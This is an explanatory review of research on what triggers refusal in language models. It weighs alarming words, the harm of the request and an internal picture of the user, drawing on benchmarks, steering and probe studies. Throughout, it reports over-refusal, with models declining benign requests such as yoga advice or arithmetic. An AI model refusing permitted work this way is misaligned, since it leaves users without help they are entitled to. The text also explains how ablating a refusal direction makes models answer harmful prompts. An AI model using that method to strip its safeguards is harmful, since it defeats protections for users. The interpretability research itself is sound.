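# What triggers refusal in language models: alarming words, or an internal picture of a vulnerable user

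## What refusal is and what might trigger it

Developers train chat models, the large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to follow most instructions and decline some. A *refusal* is a reply in which the model declines all or part of a request. If the request was safe to answer, the refusal is an *over-refusal*. A common example is a model refusing to explain how to kill a process on a computer. Researchers can measure fairly easily how often models refuse, but they disagree about what triggers a refusal inside the model, which is harder to find out.

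What counts as a refusal depends partly on the definition used. *Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026) sorted models' answers to questions about eating disorders into no refusal, partial refusal (a warning followed by usable advice) and total refusal. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) studied replies to people who disclosed suicidal thoughts. The replies it counted as refusals included those that referred the person to a helpline instead of engaging with what they had written.

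The crudest way to detect refusals is to search replies for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used this method alongside a separate check for harmful content. Used alone, it can overcount or undercount refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six commercial models on 7,664 prompts from public test sets and had two other models judge each reply. Phrase-matching gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from the judges, because that model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. It gave Claude Opus 5 a rate of 7.0%, compared with 11.5% from the judges, because Opus 5 words its refusals more conversationally.

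Measured refusal rates depend even more on the choice of prompts than on the choice of judge, so a claim that a model "over-refuses" means little unless the reader knows which test was used. XSTest is an early, hand-written collection of safe prompts with unsafe-looking wording, and Jordan's six models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of them. The same models refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer collection of safe prompts. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of the benign requests in the company's own tests on suicide and self-harm.

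Wrongly refusing and wrongly answering can both hurt people. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in mental-health conversations, users found flat refusals shaming and blaming, and clinicians thought refusals could be especially harmful to someone already in distress. Answering also carries risks. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate health and financial advice from three leading chat models on a seven-point safety scale. The advice scored 5 (safe) when the rating model had no information about the user, but 3 (somewhat unsafe) when it was given the profile of a highly vulnerable user. Kempermann and colleagues did not check the ratings against human experts at any significant scale, so the direction of the drop is more certain than its size.

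The same question can therefore deserve different replies depending on who sends it. A model that refuses because of certain words cannot make that distinction. It will turn away a worried parent for using a frightening word, but advise an ill person who asks in neutral terms. A model that infers the user's condition could do better, though it could also infer wrongly. It may be impossible to tell the two models apart from a handful of replies.

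### Refusals that the model did not write

A refusal in a commercial product may not come from the chat model, so researchers need to know that it did before they look inside the model for the trigger. Jordan distinguishes three layers at which a refusal can arise. The provider's classifier, a separate model that scans requests, may stop the request before or during generation. The chat model may write a refusal itself. Or a filter may catch the reply after the model has written it. These may look much the same to a user, but Jordan told them apart by the stop reasons and error codes that the providers' interfaces return.

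The classifier accounted for about half of the refusals recorded for Opus 5. Over the whole set of prompts, it blocked 794 requests, while Opus 5 itself refused 790. Of the blocked requests, 517 came from collections whose makers had labelled them benign. The classifier's share was larger on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of safe prompts that models often refuse. There it blocked 17.4% of prompts, and Opus 5 refused a further 6.2%, so the classifier produced nearly three quarters of the 23.6% total.

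Counting blocks also changes how the models compare. Opus 5 wrote refusals least often of the six models on OR-Bench-Hard, but adding its blocks puts its refusal rate above that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote refusals on 19.3% of the prompts. Other models met far fewer blocks, with 146 over the whole set for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol and none for GPT-5 mini or Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5.

A classifier can also respond to a user without refusing anything. Anthropic runs one on Claude.ai that scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts and, when it detects them, the site shows a banner pointing the user to helplines and trained counsellors. So a product may react to a vulnerable person even if the chat model has no internal picture of that person. Most work on the internal causes of refusal uses open-weight models, which researchers can download and run themselves without a provider's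 classifier.

### Three candidate triggers

If the model did write the refusal, one possible trigger is a *lexical cue*, a word or phrase that changes the chance of refusal whatever the request means. Such cues exist. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took 130 prompts from collections of harmful prompts, all of which eight models had answered, and added to the end of each a harm word that played no part in the request. Refusal rose in every model, by between 10 and 49 percentage points. It is not yet known how much of ordinary refusal works this way.

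Another possible trigger is the *harm of the request*. The model works out what the user wants to know or have done, and refuses if an answer would do damage. This takes some grasp of meaning, since the model should ignore the word "kill" in a programming question but give great weight to a dangerous request in mild language. Harm is worth considering separately because Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent the harmfulness of an instruction separately from the tendency to refuse it. In a post summarising the work, they write that a model may refuse an instruction even when it classes that instruction as harmless.

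The remaining candidate is the *user model*, the information about the user that a language model holds in its activations and uses. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it reads. There is now evidence that models hold such information. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a method that compresses a model's beliefs about its user into a short vector. Researchers can read the user's inferred attributes from the vector, or edit it and write it back, which changes both the beliefs and the replies.

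People often ask only whether refusal is triggered by alarming words or by an internal picture of a vulnerable user. Leaving out the harmfulness of the request makes the user model look better supported than it is. Suppose a model still refuses after someone has removed every alarming word from the prompt. This is evidence against lexical cues, but it doesn't show that the model has formed any picture of the user, because a model that detects harm in the request would refuse it whoever had sent it.

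The user model covers two different beliefs. *User vulnerability* is a condition of the person asking, such as illness, crisis or youth, that makes an ordinary answer riskier for them. *User intent* is the model's estimate of what the person wants, from benign to adversarial. Vulnerability and hostility can occur separately, as in a teenager with anorexia who means no harm or a fraudster in good health. Suspected hostility is a reason to withhold something, while suspected vulnerability is often a reason to say more and to say it differently.

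Some of the best-known evidence that user models affect refusal is about intent. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) altered a model's internal estimate of whether its user was, for instance, altruistic or selfish, and found that this changed how readily it answered dangerous queries. The result is about trust, and it is not evidence that models refuse in order to protect people who are unwell. Goel and colleagues make a related distinction between disclosing suicidal thoughts and requesting instructions for suicide, because a model that treats the two alike will withhold engagement from someone who is expressing distress.

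### One question in four versions

Eating disorders make a useful test case because an ordinary question and a risky one can be worded identically. Many people ask about fasting for religious or medical reasons, or out of curiosity. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer for Whom?*, point out that advice suitable for one person may harm another with an underlying vulnerability, and that refusing all questions about food, exercise or appearance would treat everyday concerns as illness. They add that people with eating disorders may see the disorder as part of who they are and pursue its goals in good faith. Such a person has no hostile intent and may see nothing to disclose.

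Take the question "How long can a person safely go without eating?" and put it to a model in four ways:

- (a) plainly, with nothing before or after it;
- (b) with an alarming word added that has nothing to do with the question, such as "bomb" at the end;
- (c) after a sentence in which the user says that they have an eating disorder, which is an *explicit disclosure*;
- (d) after earlier messages that hint at a disorder without naming it, in which the user mentions guilt after meals and anxiety about eating with other people.

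The hints in (d) are among the implicit cues that Wang and colleagues list. The general design resembles that of Pucci and colleagues, who built each prompt from a context and a request, as in "I have anorexia. Can I eat butter?", and varied the risk in each part separately. The design here keeps the request fixed and changes only what surrounds it.

| Version | Lexical cues | Harm of the request | Picture of a vulnerable user |
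|---|---|---|---|
| (a) plain | baseline | baseline | baseline |
| (b) alarming word added | more refusal | same as (a) | same as (a) |
| (c) disorder disclosed | more refusal, if the disorder's name is itself a cue | same as (a) | a different reply, which may be a refusal |
| (d) disorder hinted at | same as (a), if the hints contain no cue | same as (a) | a different reply, if the model picks up the hints |

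A rise in refusal under version (c), the obvious experiment to run, would fit almost every explanation, because the user has disclosed a vulnerability and the prompt now contains the words "eating disorder". Version (b) isolates the effect of words much better, since neither of the other explanations predicts that an irrelevant word would increase refusal. Version (d) is the most promising test of whether the model's picture of the user triggers refusal, though even there the talk of guilt and meals might act as a weak cue.

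To distinguish the explanations, "harm of the request" has to mean the harm an answer would do regardless of who asked. A defender of the harm explanation can object to the third column on the grounds that harm depends on circumstances, so a sensible model should judge the request in (c) to be more harmful than the request in (a). A sensible model should do so, but because the request is the same in both versions, only information about the person could raise the estimate of harm. A model that uses this information is still relying on a user model, though indirectly, through its estimate of harm.

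The last column reads "a different reply" because a model can notice vulnerability without refusing. Anthropic says it wants Claude to respond compassionately to someone with suicidal thoughts and point them towards human support. Wang and colleagues score a flat refusal separately from a reply that avoids the risk and still engages with the person. So if a model recognised the disorder in (d) and answered with care, a count of refusals would not show that it had noticed.

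None of the four versions suggests hostile intent. The story would have to change to do that, for example by having the user ask how long a relative could go without food because the user plans to withhold it. The final question could keep the same wording, and the user would be no more vulnerable than before. A model that refused because of the hostile intent would be using its picture of the user, but a different part of that picture from the one (c) and (d) test.

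### Looking inside the model

Models are unreliable at explaining why they refuse, which is why researchers study their activations instead of just asking them. When Jordan asked Opus 5 to write questions that it would itself find hard to answer, only 22.5% of them drew refusals under the study's screening rule. The figure was 70% when another model wrote the questions after seeing examples that Opus 5 had declined and examples it had answered.

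A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector for each token, typically a list of several thousand numbers, called the token's *activation* or hidden state. Researchers who study refusal look especially at the last few tokens before the reply, where the model has processed the whole prompt and is about to produce its first word.

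We can picture an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and a *direction* as an arrow in that space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, which *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) adopts, models often represent concepts as directions, and the further an activation lies along a concept's direction, the more of the concept is present. Projection measures this distance by multiplying the activation and the direction entry by entry and adding up the products.

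Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the refusal direction be r = (0.6, 0.8), an arrow of length 1. Suppose the plain question (a) produces the activation (1, −0.5) and the version with the alarming word (b) produces (2, 1). These numbers are invented. The projections are:

- for (a): 1 × 0.6 + (−0.5) × 0.8 = 0.2
- for (b): 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0

The added word has moved the activation well along the refusal direction, but this alone does not show that the shift affects the reply. To test that, researchers change the activation and let the model continue from there. *Steering* adds a chosen vector. Adding 3r to the activation for (a) gives (2.8, 1.9), whose projection onto r is 3.2. If r governs refusal, the model should now refuse the plain question. *Ablation* removes the activation's component along r and leaves everything at right angles to r unchanged. For (b), that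 means subtracting 2.0 × r, which leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose projection onto r is zero.

Arditi and colleagues compared activations on harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found a direction that suppressed refusal when removed and induced it when added. With the direction added, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. The researchers had caused this refusal by adding a vector, yet the model still produced a safety reason for it. A refusal that mentions the user's wellbeing is therefore weak evidence that concern for the user's wellbeing triggered it.

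Finding that a model refuses through a single direction also does not establish what triggered the refusal. The direction lies near the output end of the process, and an alarming word, a harmful request or a worrying user could each push the model's activations along it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that steering reduces a rich internal structure to one coarse control over behaviour.

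For the step before, researchers need to read other properties, such as whether the activations carry the information that the user is ill. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that they train for this purpose on activations with known labels. It computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, adds a constant, and squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1:

probability = σ(u · x + c)

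Here x is the activation, u holds the learned weights, c is the constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If u equaled the arrow r above and c were −1, the probe would give 0.31 for version (a) and 0.73 for version (b). A probe measures activations without changing them, so it can detect information that the model doesn't use. It can also score well by picking up only the wording of the prompt.

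Probes also detect only the concepts that researchers choose to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions without labels and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. For example, it could rebuild the activation (2, 1) as 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1.0 × (0.8, −0.6). Each direction in the dictionary is called an SAE *feature*, and researchers guess what it stands for from the texts on which it is most active.

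In the running example, a supporter of the user-model explanation would hope to find a feature that is active in (c) and (d) and inactive in (a) and (b). They would then have to turn that feature down and see whether the reply to (d) changes back to the one the model gives to (a).

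## The view that alarming words trigger refusal

The simplest account of refusal is that models react to alarming words. In safety training, words such as "kill" and "bomb" appear mostly in requests that the model should decline, so it may learn to decline any request containing them, whatever the rest of the sentence means. *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (2026) attributes over-refusal to aggressive verbs in particular, because they appear in training data mainly alongside refusals.

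*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic test. It contains 250 safe questions, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?", and 200 unsafe ones for contrast, so a question about killing a Python process has a counterpart about killing a person. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. When the researchers removed its system prompt (the developer's instructions that a model reads before the conversation), full refusals fell to 14%.

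Röttger and colleagues called the cause "lexical overfitting" and suspected that "killing" had appeared mostly in unsafe contexts in Llama 2's safety training. They could not check because Meta had not published the data. Some of their own examples fit the explanation badly. When they asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, Llama 2 declined to advise on harming anyone "whether in a video game or in real life", so it had evidently processed the harmless context.

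Newer models soon answered nearly all of the safe questions, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automatically generated harder ones for *OR-Bench*. A lightly restricted model wrote harmful requests in ten categories and rewrote each as five milder prompts. Three other models then voted on which of these were safe. This gave 80,000 prompts, including the thousand or so that make up OR-Bench-Hard, along with 600 toxic prompts for comparison. Across 32 models, those that refused more of the toxic prompts also tended to refuse more of the safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Either a crude reaction to words or a cautious judgement of harm would produce that pattern. Because the rewritten prompts share both topics and words with harmful requests, OR-Bench can measure over-refusal but can't show what causes it.

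Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, looked for the explanation inside two small models, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B. They asked the models to classify XSTest sentences as safe or unsafe, then estimated how much each word contributed to the answer. The estimate combined the model's attention weights, which govern how much it draws on one token when processing another, with the sensitivity of the answer to those weights. Words like "kill" contributed about as much in safe sentences as in unsafe ones, and Shi and colleagues concluded that the models were using such words as a shortcut.

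The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion. Even a model that understands both sentences perfectly must use the word "kill" to do so, and classifying a sentence is a different task from refusing a request. Their behavioural results are more persuasive. They replaced one word in ordinary factual questions with a variable named "unethical", after defining the variable as the missing word. On one question set, three sizes of Llama 2 went from refusing no questions to refusing all of them, while GPT-4 refused 10%.

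Shi and colleagues also reduced over-refusal by finding the tendencies that a safety-minded system prompt strengthens and subtracting them from the model's output. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) points out that a fixed subtraction like this cannot restore refusal when a query is malicious. The subtraction acts on refusal in general, so its success is little evidence that alarming words caused the over-refusal.

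### Changing one word at a time

A better test changes only one word. Zhang and colleagues ran this test on eight open-weight models from four families, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The rise in refusal after an irrelevant harm word ranged from 10 points in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 49 in the largest. This counts slightly against the idea that refusal is a primitive reflex, since one might expect such a reflex to fade as models become more capable.

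Zhang and colleagues studied the effect most closely in Qwen3.5-4B, using 321 prompts and a list of 99 harm words. Inserting one of the words raised refusal by 32 points at the start of the prompt, 18 in the middle and 30 at the end. To test whether the model had failed to notice that the word did not belong, they asked it in a separate chat to name the word that someone had inserted by accident. On prompts where it named the right word with a probability above 90%, refusal still rose by 31, 19 and 33 points.

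Alarming words also raised refusal on harmless prompts. Zhang and colleagues took 20 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refused less than 1% of the time and appended ten words to which it was especially sensitive, mostly sexual terms and slurs. Refusal rose by 37 points more than it did with neutral words. The earlier prompts were all labelled "harmful", so a stray word may only have tipped a model that was already close to refusing, but that cannot explain the rise on harmless prompts.

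Their other experiment removed a cue instead of adding one. They took benign OR-Bench-Hard prompts that a model refused and replaced the word that seemed to contribute most to the refusal with a synonym that had no association with harm. This lowered refusal by 3 to 28 points across the eight models. Replacing an inert word changed refusal by at most 2 points, so rewording a prompt does not by itself make a model more willing to answer.

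### A common direction for harm words

If many different words make a model more likely to refuse, they might do so through a common internal signal. Zhang and colleagues looked for one by combining each of 96 prompts with each of 24 word pairs. Each pair matched a harm word with a neutral word of similar length, such as "bomb" with "garden" or "illegal" with "compass". They appended each word to the prompt separately and recorded the model's activations just before it began its reply. Subtracting the neutral word's activations from the harm word's cancels what the two share, including the effect of appending any word at all.

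For prompt p and word pair w, this leaves a shift D, which they split into four parts:

D(p, w) = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p, w)

Here μ is the average shift over all prompts and words. A is how far a particular prompt departs from that average, B is how far a particular word departs from it, and I is the interaction between a particular prompt and word.

An invented example with single numbers in place of vectors shows how the split works. Suppose "bomb" and "illegal" produce shifts of 6 and 3 on one prompt, and 2 and 1 on another. The overall average, μ, is 3. The first prompt averages 4.5, which is 1.5 above μ, so its A is 1.5. "Bomb" averages 4, so its B is 1. These three parts add up to 5.5, but the actual shift for "bomb" on the first prompt was 6, so the interaction is the remaining 0.5.

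In Qwen3.5-4B, the shared part μ made up 30% of the shift's squared length, the prompt part 32%, the word part 15% and the interaction 23%. For 21 of the 24 harm words, the average shift pointed in nearly the same direction as μ. The other three, "rifle", "bomb" and "grenade", also had the weakest effects on refusal.

The shared part was twice as large as everything specific to individual words, which gives the vocabulary view some support. There does seem to be something like a common alarm. But the prompt part and the interaction together account for 55% of the shift, so unlike a fixed list of forbidden words, the same word moves the model by different amounts, and partly in different directions, depending on the request it follows.

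The shared direction also predicted refusal on new material. Zhang and colleagues recomputed it without some of the prompts and words, then tested it on combinations of those they had left out. The shift went the expected way in 95% of cases. After they removed the average effects of each prompt and word, the size of the shift had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the change in refusal.

To test whether the direction affects refusal, they steered each model along its own version of the direction, in multiples of μ. Subtracting 1.5μ from the activations on prompts that ended in a harm word lowered refusal by 9 to 28 points, which was 41% to 92% of the rise the word had caused. Adding 1.5μ on the original prompts, which had no added harm word, raised refusal by 4 to 39 points. Steering half as far had a smaller effect in each case, and random directions of the same length changed refusal by at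 most 2 points.

This is good causal evidence that the signal matters. The signal controls refusal even though it comes from prompts that are identical except for single words. By contrast, Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction came from instructions that differ in meaning as well as wording.

### Ranking 71,583 words

Zhang and colleagues used the direction to measure the effect of 71,583 English words, appending each to 48 benign prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refused and recording how far it moved the activations along the direction. Sexual terms, slurs and terms for violent crimes ranked highest. All 99 harm words from the insertion experiment ranked above the 84th percentile, with "bomb" at the 97th. The lowest-ranked words lowered refusal.

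The ranking predicted changes in refusal well. The researchers took 40 words from across the ranking and appended them to 64 new prompts that the model refused about half the time. Words from the bottom 1% lowered refusal by 16.5 points, and words from the top 1% raised it by 36.7. The rank correlation between a word's measured shift and the change in refusal was 0.92. In the other seven models, each with its own ranking, the correlation was between 0.54 and 0.96. The eight rankings agreed only moderately, although 60 words were in the top 1% of all of them.

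The ranking was also useful for words that play a normal part in a request. Zhang and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked word in each refused OR-Bench-Hard prompt, and also used the ranking to choose the synonym. This lowered the refusal rate by 5 to 29 percentage points, compared with 1 to 5 points for replacing an inert word. Most of the reduction came from replacing the right word, since the ranking's synonym lowered refusal by only 2 to 8 points more than one picked at random from the same candidates.

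### How training could attach refusal to words

Zhang and colleagues studied finished models, and they acknowledge that their experiments do not show that safety training created the sensitivity. Röttger and colleagues' guess about the training data therefore needed a separate test. Kim and Kim (2026) ran one in *Refuse without Refusal* by changing the training data and observing what the model learned.

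Kim and Kim fine-tuned models that had no chat training on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, each paired with a reply explaining what was wrong with the request. In five variants of the data, they added a stock refusal sentence to the start of the reply only if the harmful request contained one chosen word, which affected about 51 of the 256 replies. They tested every variant on 50 safe questions for each word. The table shows the share of safe questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered.

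| Word in the safe question | No stock refusals in training | Stock refusals tied to this word | Stock refusals tied to another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 70% | 80–86% |
| kill | 82% | 76% | 80–86% |
| money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| steal | 64% | 52% | 64–70% |
| shoot | 88% | 72% | 88–90% |

The vocabulary view predicts the effects for "shoot", "steal" and "drug". The drop for "money" is mostly not specific to that word, since compliance fell to 42% whichever other word the refusals accompanied, and the drop for "kill" is three questions out of 50. Three other models showed the same pattern for nearly every word. A few dozen examples are apparently enough to make a model refuse some questions containing a particular word, even when its meaning there is harmless.

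When Kim and Kim trained Llama-3.1-8B only on the explanations, without the stock sentences, it answered 71% of XSTest's safe questions, up from 39%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test set and rose from 2% to 6% on another.

Reinforcement learning can make refusal depend even more on alarming words. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the words that most affected refusal in 150 harmful prompts, then had another model write 150 benign prompts containing the same words. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with standard safety training withheld harmful answers on 98.67% of the harmful prompts, but it also refused 94.67% of the benign ones. When Liu and colleagues added similar benign prompts to the training, the refusal rate on benign prompts fell to 32.67%, and the model remained almost as safe on the harmful ones. The benign versions often kept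 the topic as well as the words, for example by turning an attack into a question about defence, so the 94.67% cannot be attributed to words alone.

### Triggers that contain no alarming words

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also lead it to associate their harmless parts with refusal, because the whole request is paired with the refusal. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call these parts *refusal triggers*. They give the example of a request for help creating a fake testimonial video, in which actors would pose as real customers. The deception is harmful, but the request also contains harmless parts, such as "Can you help me" and the idea of making a video.

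Researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request to keep only its harmless content, and kept the result only if GPT-4o was willing to answer it. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. They then tested the rewritten requests on a version of Llama 3 that had been largely willing to answer anything. Before safety training, the model refused 3.6% of the rewritten requests. It refused all of them after training on harmful requests alone, and 71.4% when the training also included ordinary instructions with helpful answers.

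The researchers next reworded the cleaned requests in three steps. Using different words for the same content lowered the refusal rate only from 71.4% to 70.6%. Dropping one element of the content lowered it to 64.3%, and a much looser version lowered it to 45.4%. If particular words had caused these refusals, the first step should have made the largest difference. The model seems to have learned to refuse certain subjects and situations, which is a shallow habit but different from reacting to alarming words.

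Xue and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the activations of Llama 2 after safety training. For each benign question in a test set, they found the 5 to 20 most similar triggers. They measured similarity by the angle between activations at the last token, averaged over the layers from the 15th onwards. Questions the model refused were closer to the triggers than questions it answered were. This fits their explanation, but the triggers came from harmful requests and presumably resemble them, so the result may only reflect that the refused questions were closer to the harmful requests themselves.

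To reduce over-refusal, they trained the model to answer the triggers, replacing about 22,000 general instructions in the training mix with 248 benign examples built from them. On the Llama 3 model, the refusal rate fell from 57.2% to 21.1% on a set of general questions, and from 99.85% to 59.2% on OR-Bench-Hard. Safety declined modestly, with successful harmful requests rising from 1.4% to 8.0% on one safety test. Over-refusal for this model remained above its level before safety training on all five benign test sets, although the paper describes it as falling below that level. The paper also counts refusals by matching refusal phrases, which can misjudge replies.

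When its training data included general instructions, the safety-trained Llama 3 model refused 95.75% of a set of arithmetic word problems. With the trigger examples, it refused 1%. Alarming words can hardly explain why a model refuses arithmetic. The model had learned to refuse far too broadly, and examples close to the harmful data taught it to refuse more narrowly.

### Whether the added word changes the request

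The most serious objection to the insertion experiments is that the model may consider the added word relevant to the request. When Zhang and colleagues appended their ten sensitive words to harmless prompts, the model treated the word as part of the request in 98.6% of the refusals. Someone who ends a request for a recipe with a sexual term might want something sexual. A model that can spot a stray word in a separate chat may still take that word into account when it answers.

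So version (b) of the fasting question, which adds "bomb" at the end, may not isolate the effect of the word itself. If the model reads "bomb" as part of the question, it could refuse because it judges the whole request to be odder and more dangerous. In that case, the insertion results show that one word can cause a refusal, but not that the model ignored the request's meaning.

The synonym swaps are the best reply to this objection. They add nothing to the prompt and are supposed to leave the request unchanged, yet refusal falls. This reply depends on the synonyms preserving the request, and many did not. Zhang and colleagues asked two language models that took no part in the rewriting whether each new prompt still made the same request. One accepted 61% of the swaps in the main experiment, and the other accepted 79%. For the swaps guided by the vocabulary ranking, they accepted only 33%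 and 53%.

Among the main experiment's swaps that the stricter judge accepted, refusal still fell by 2 to 16 points, compared with 1 to 4 points at most for inert words. This is the fairest estimate of a purely lexical effect in these experiments. It is smaller than the headline figure of up to 28 points, but hard to dismiss. A model that refuses a harmless request because a word hints at bad intentions is still giving that word too much weight. A critic could argue that even close synonyms differ in what they hint at, since people with bad aims may favour certain words.

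The swaps also lowered refusal of harmful prompts by 8 to 23 points. For about a quarter of those prompts, no harmless-sounding word had the same meaning. In these cases the alarming word names the harm, and a model that reacts to it may be interpreting the request correctly.

Context matters more than a strict vocabulary view implies. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their ranking on 40 thoroughly harmless prompts, the new order correlated only 0.32 with the old one. "Bomb" dropped from the 97th percentile to the 70th, and "shoot" from the 91st to the 25th. The direction also separates different uses of the same word. When a safe and an unsafe XSTest prompt both contained "kill", the activations distinguished them 94% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the model.

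The timing of the computation is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. At the harm word, the activations differ from those for the neutral word, but the differences are mostly specific to the word and barely predict refusal. The shared signal appears later, at the end of the prompt. In Qwen3.5-4B, 73% of the signal came from the MLPs, which process one token's activation at a time, and nearly all of the signal came from the later layers. Direct attention to the harm word contributed about 1%, and the model attended no more to harm words than to neutral ones. This is hard to reconcile with Shi and colleagues' account of excessive attention, although they used older models and a different task.

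A late computation could still be simple. Zhang and colleagues could predict much of a word's effect (correlation 0.78) from its embedding, the vector that represents the word before the model has processed any context. These measurements would result if the model looked up how alarming a word is and added the result late, or if it formed a judgement of the whole request in which the word counts heavily.

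The evidence supports a limited effect of vocabulary on refusal that is partly independent of meaning. Even when Zhang and colleagues subtracted three times the average harm-word shift from Qwen3.5-4B, its over-refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard fell only from 88.6% to 67.1%. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), harm has more than twice the weight of alarming wording in predicting refusal, on prompts chosen to vary the two separately.

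## The view that the model judges the harm of the request

Models are good at recognising harmful requests when asked to. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) had three open-weight models of 4 to 14 billion parameters label prompts from four public collections as safe or unsafe. Every model labelled at least 96.5% of the prompts in each collection correctly. In safety training, a model learns to refuse harmful requests that vary in subject and wording but would all do damage if answered. A model that can already recognise harm can easily learn to refuse on that basis, and this rule would work better than a list of words on requests unlike any it has seen.

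That is only an argument about what training ought to produce. To show that refusal depends on a judgement of harm, researchers have to find that judgement in the model's activations before it starts to reply, and show that changing it changes whether the model refuses. Most attempts build on the method that Arditi and colleagues used in 2024 to find the refusal direction.

### How to compute a refusal direction

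Arditi and colleagues started with 128 harmful instructions from public test collections and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They ran each model on both sets and recorded its activations at the template tokens, the fixed markup that follows the user's text and tells the model that its own turn has come. For each layer l and each template position i, they averaged the activations x over each set and subtracted:

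r(l, i) = mean of x(l, i) over harmful prompts − mean of x(l, i) over harmless prompts

The peculiarities of single prompts tend to average out, leaving the difference between the two sets. Suppose, in a made-up two-dimensional example, that the harmful average is (1.7, 1.1) and the harmless average is (0.5, −0.5). Subtracting the second from the first gives r = (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2. Dividing r by that length gives (0.6, 0.8), the refusal direction used in the earlier worked example.

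This produces many candidates. Llama 3 8B, with 32 layers and five template tokens, has 160. To choose among them, Arditi and colleagues used 32 more prompts of each kind and a quick measure of refusal that needs no full reply:

refusal score = log(P / (1 − P))

P is the probability that the reply opens with a token that typically begins the model's refusals, such as "I" in "I cannot". The selected direction was the candidate whose removal lowered the score most on harmful prompts. Adding it also had to produce a positive average score on harmless prompts, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on those prompts nearly unchanged. Candidates from the last fifth of the layers were excluded because a direction there might only block the word "I". The selected directions came from between a quarter and just over three quarters of the way through the layers, and in nine of the 13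 models they came from the last token before the reply.

With r̂ standing for r scaled to length 1, the two interventions are:

- addition: x′ = x + r
- ablation: x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Adding the direction at a single layer was enough to induce refusal. Ablation removed the component along that direction at every layer and token, so that later layers could not restore it. In Llama 3 8B, ablation lowered the average score on harmful prompts to −9.7, or odds of about 1 to 16,000 that the reply opens like a refusal. Addition raised the average on harmless prompts to 7.7, or odds of about 2,000 to 1. Ablation lowered most models' scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning by less than one percentage point, so the direction is fairly specific to refusal.

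The models in that study are now several generations old, and later work has qualified the claim that there is only one such direction. The study still shows that refusal in those models could be switched on and off at one place. It is much weaker evidence about what triggers refusal, because the harmful prompts differed from the harmless ones in harmfulness, in vocabulary, and in whether the models refused them. Subtracting one average from the other cannot show which of these differences the direction captures. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" and that they named it only for what it does.

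### Harmfulness and refusal in different places

Separating harm from refusal requires prompts where one occurs without the other. Zhao and colleagues, in the work on harmfulness and refusal mentioned earlier, collected harmful instructions that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They studied versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, and compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's closing markup. They chose these positions because they had noticed that refusal depends partly on the template tokens between them.

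At each position they located two clusters of ordinary cases, one of harmful instructions that the model refused and one of harmless instructions that it accepted. They then checked which cluster the odd cases were closer to.

| Instruction | At the last token of the instruction | At the last token of the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answers | nearer the refused harmful cluster | nearer the accepted harmless cluster |
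| Harmless, but the model refuses | nearer the accepted harmless cluster | nearer the refused harmful cluster |

The activations group requests by harm at the last token of the instruction and by the model's behaviour a few tokens later. Zhao and colleagues also examined the neighbouring tokens, and the last token of the instruction was the only one where the activations grouped both kinds of odd case by harm in all the models.

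They considered another explanation for the right-hand column. The model may still be sorting instructions by harm at the end of the prompt, and answering these harmful ones because it misclassifies them as harmless. The clusters alone cannot rule this out, so they turned to steering.

The researchers first computed a harmfulness direction by subtracting the centre of the harmless cluster from the centre of the harmful one, both taken at the end of the instruction. In Llama 2, its cosine with the refusal direction was only about 0.1, where 1 means two directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. But adding either direction made the models refuse harmless instructions, so counting refusals could not show that the two did different things.

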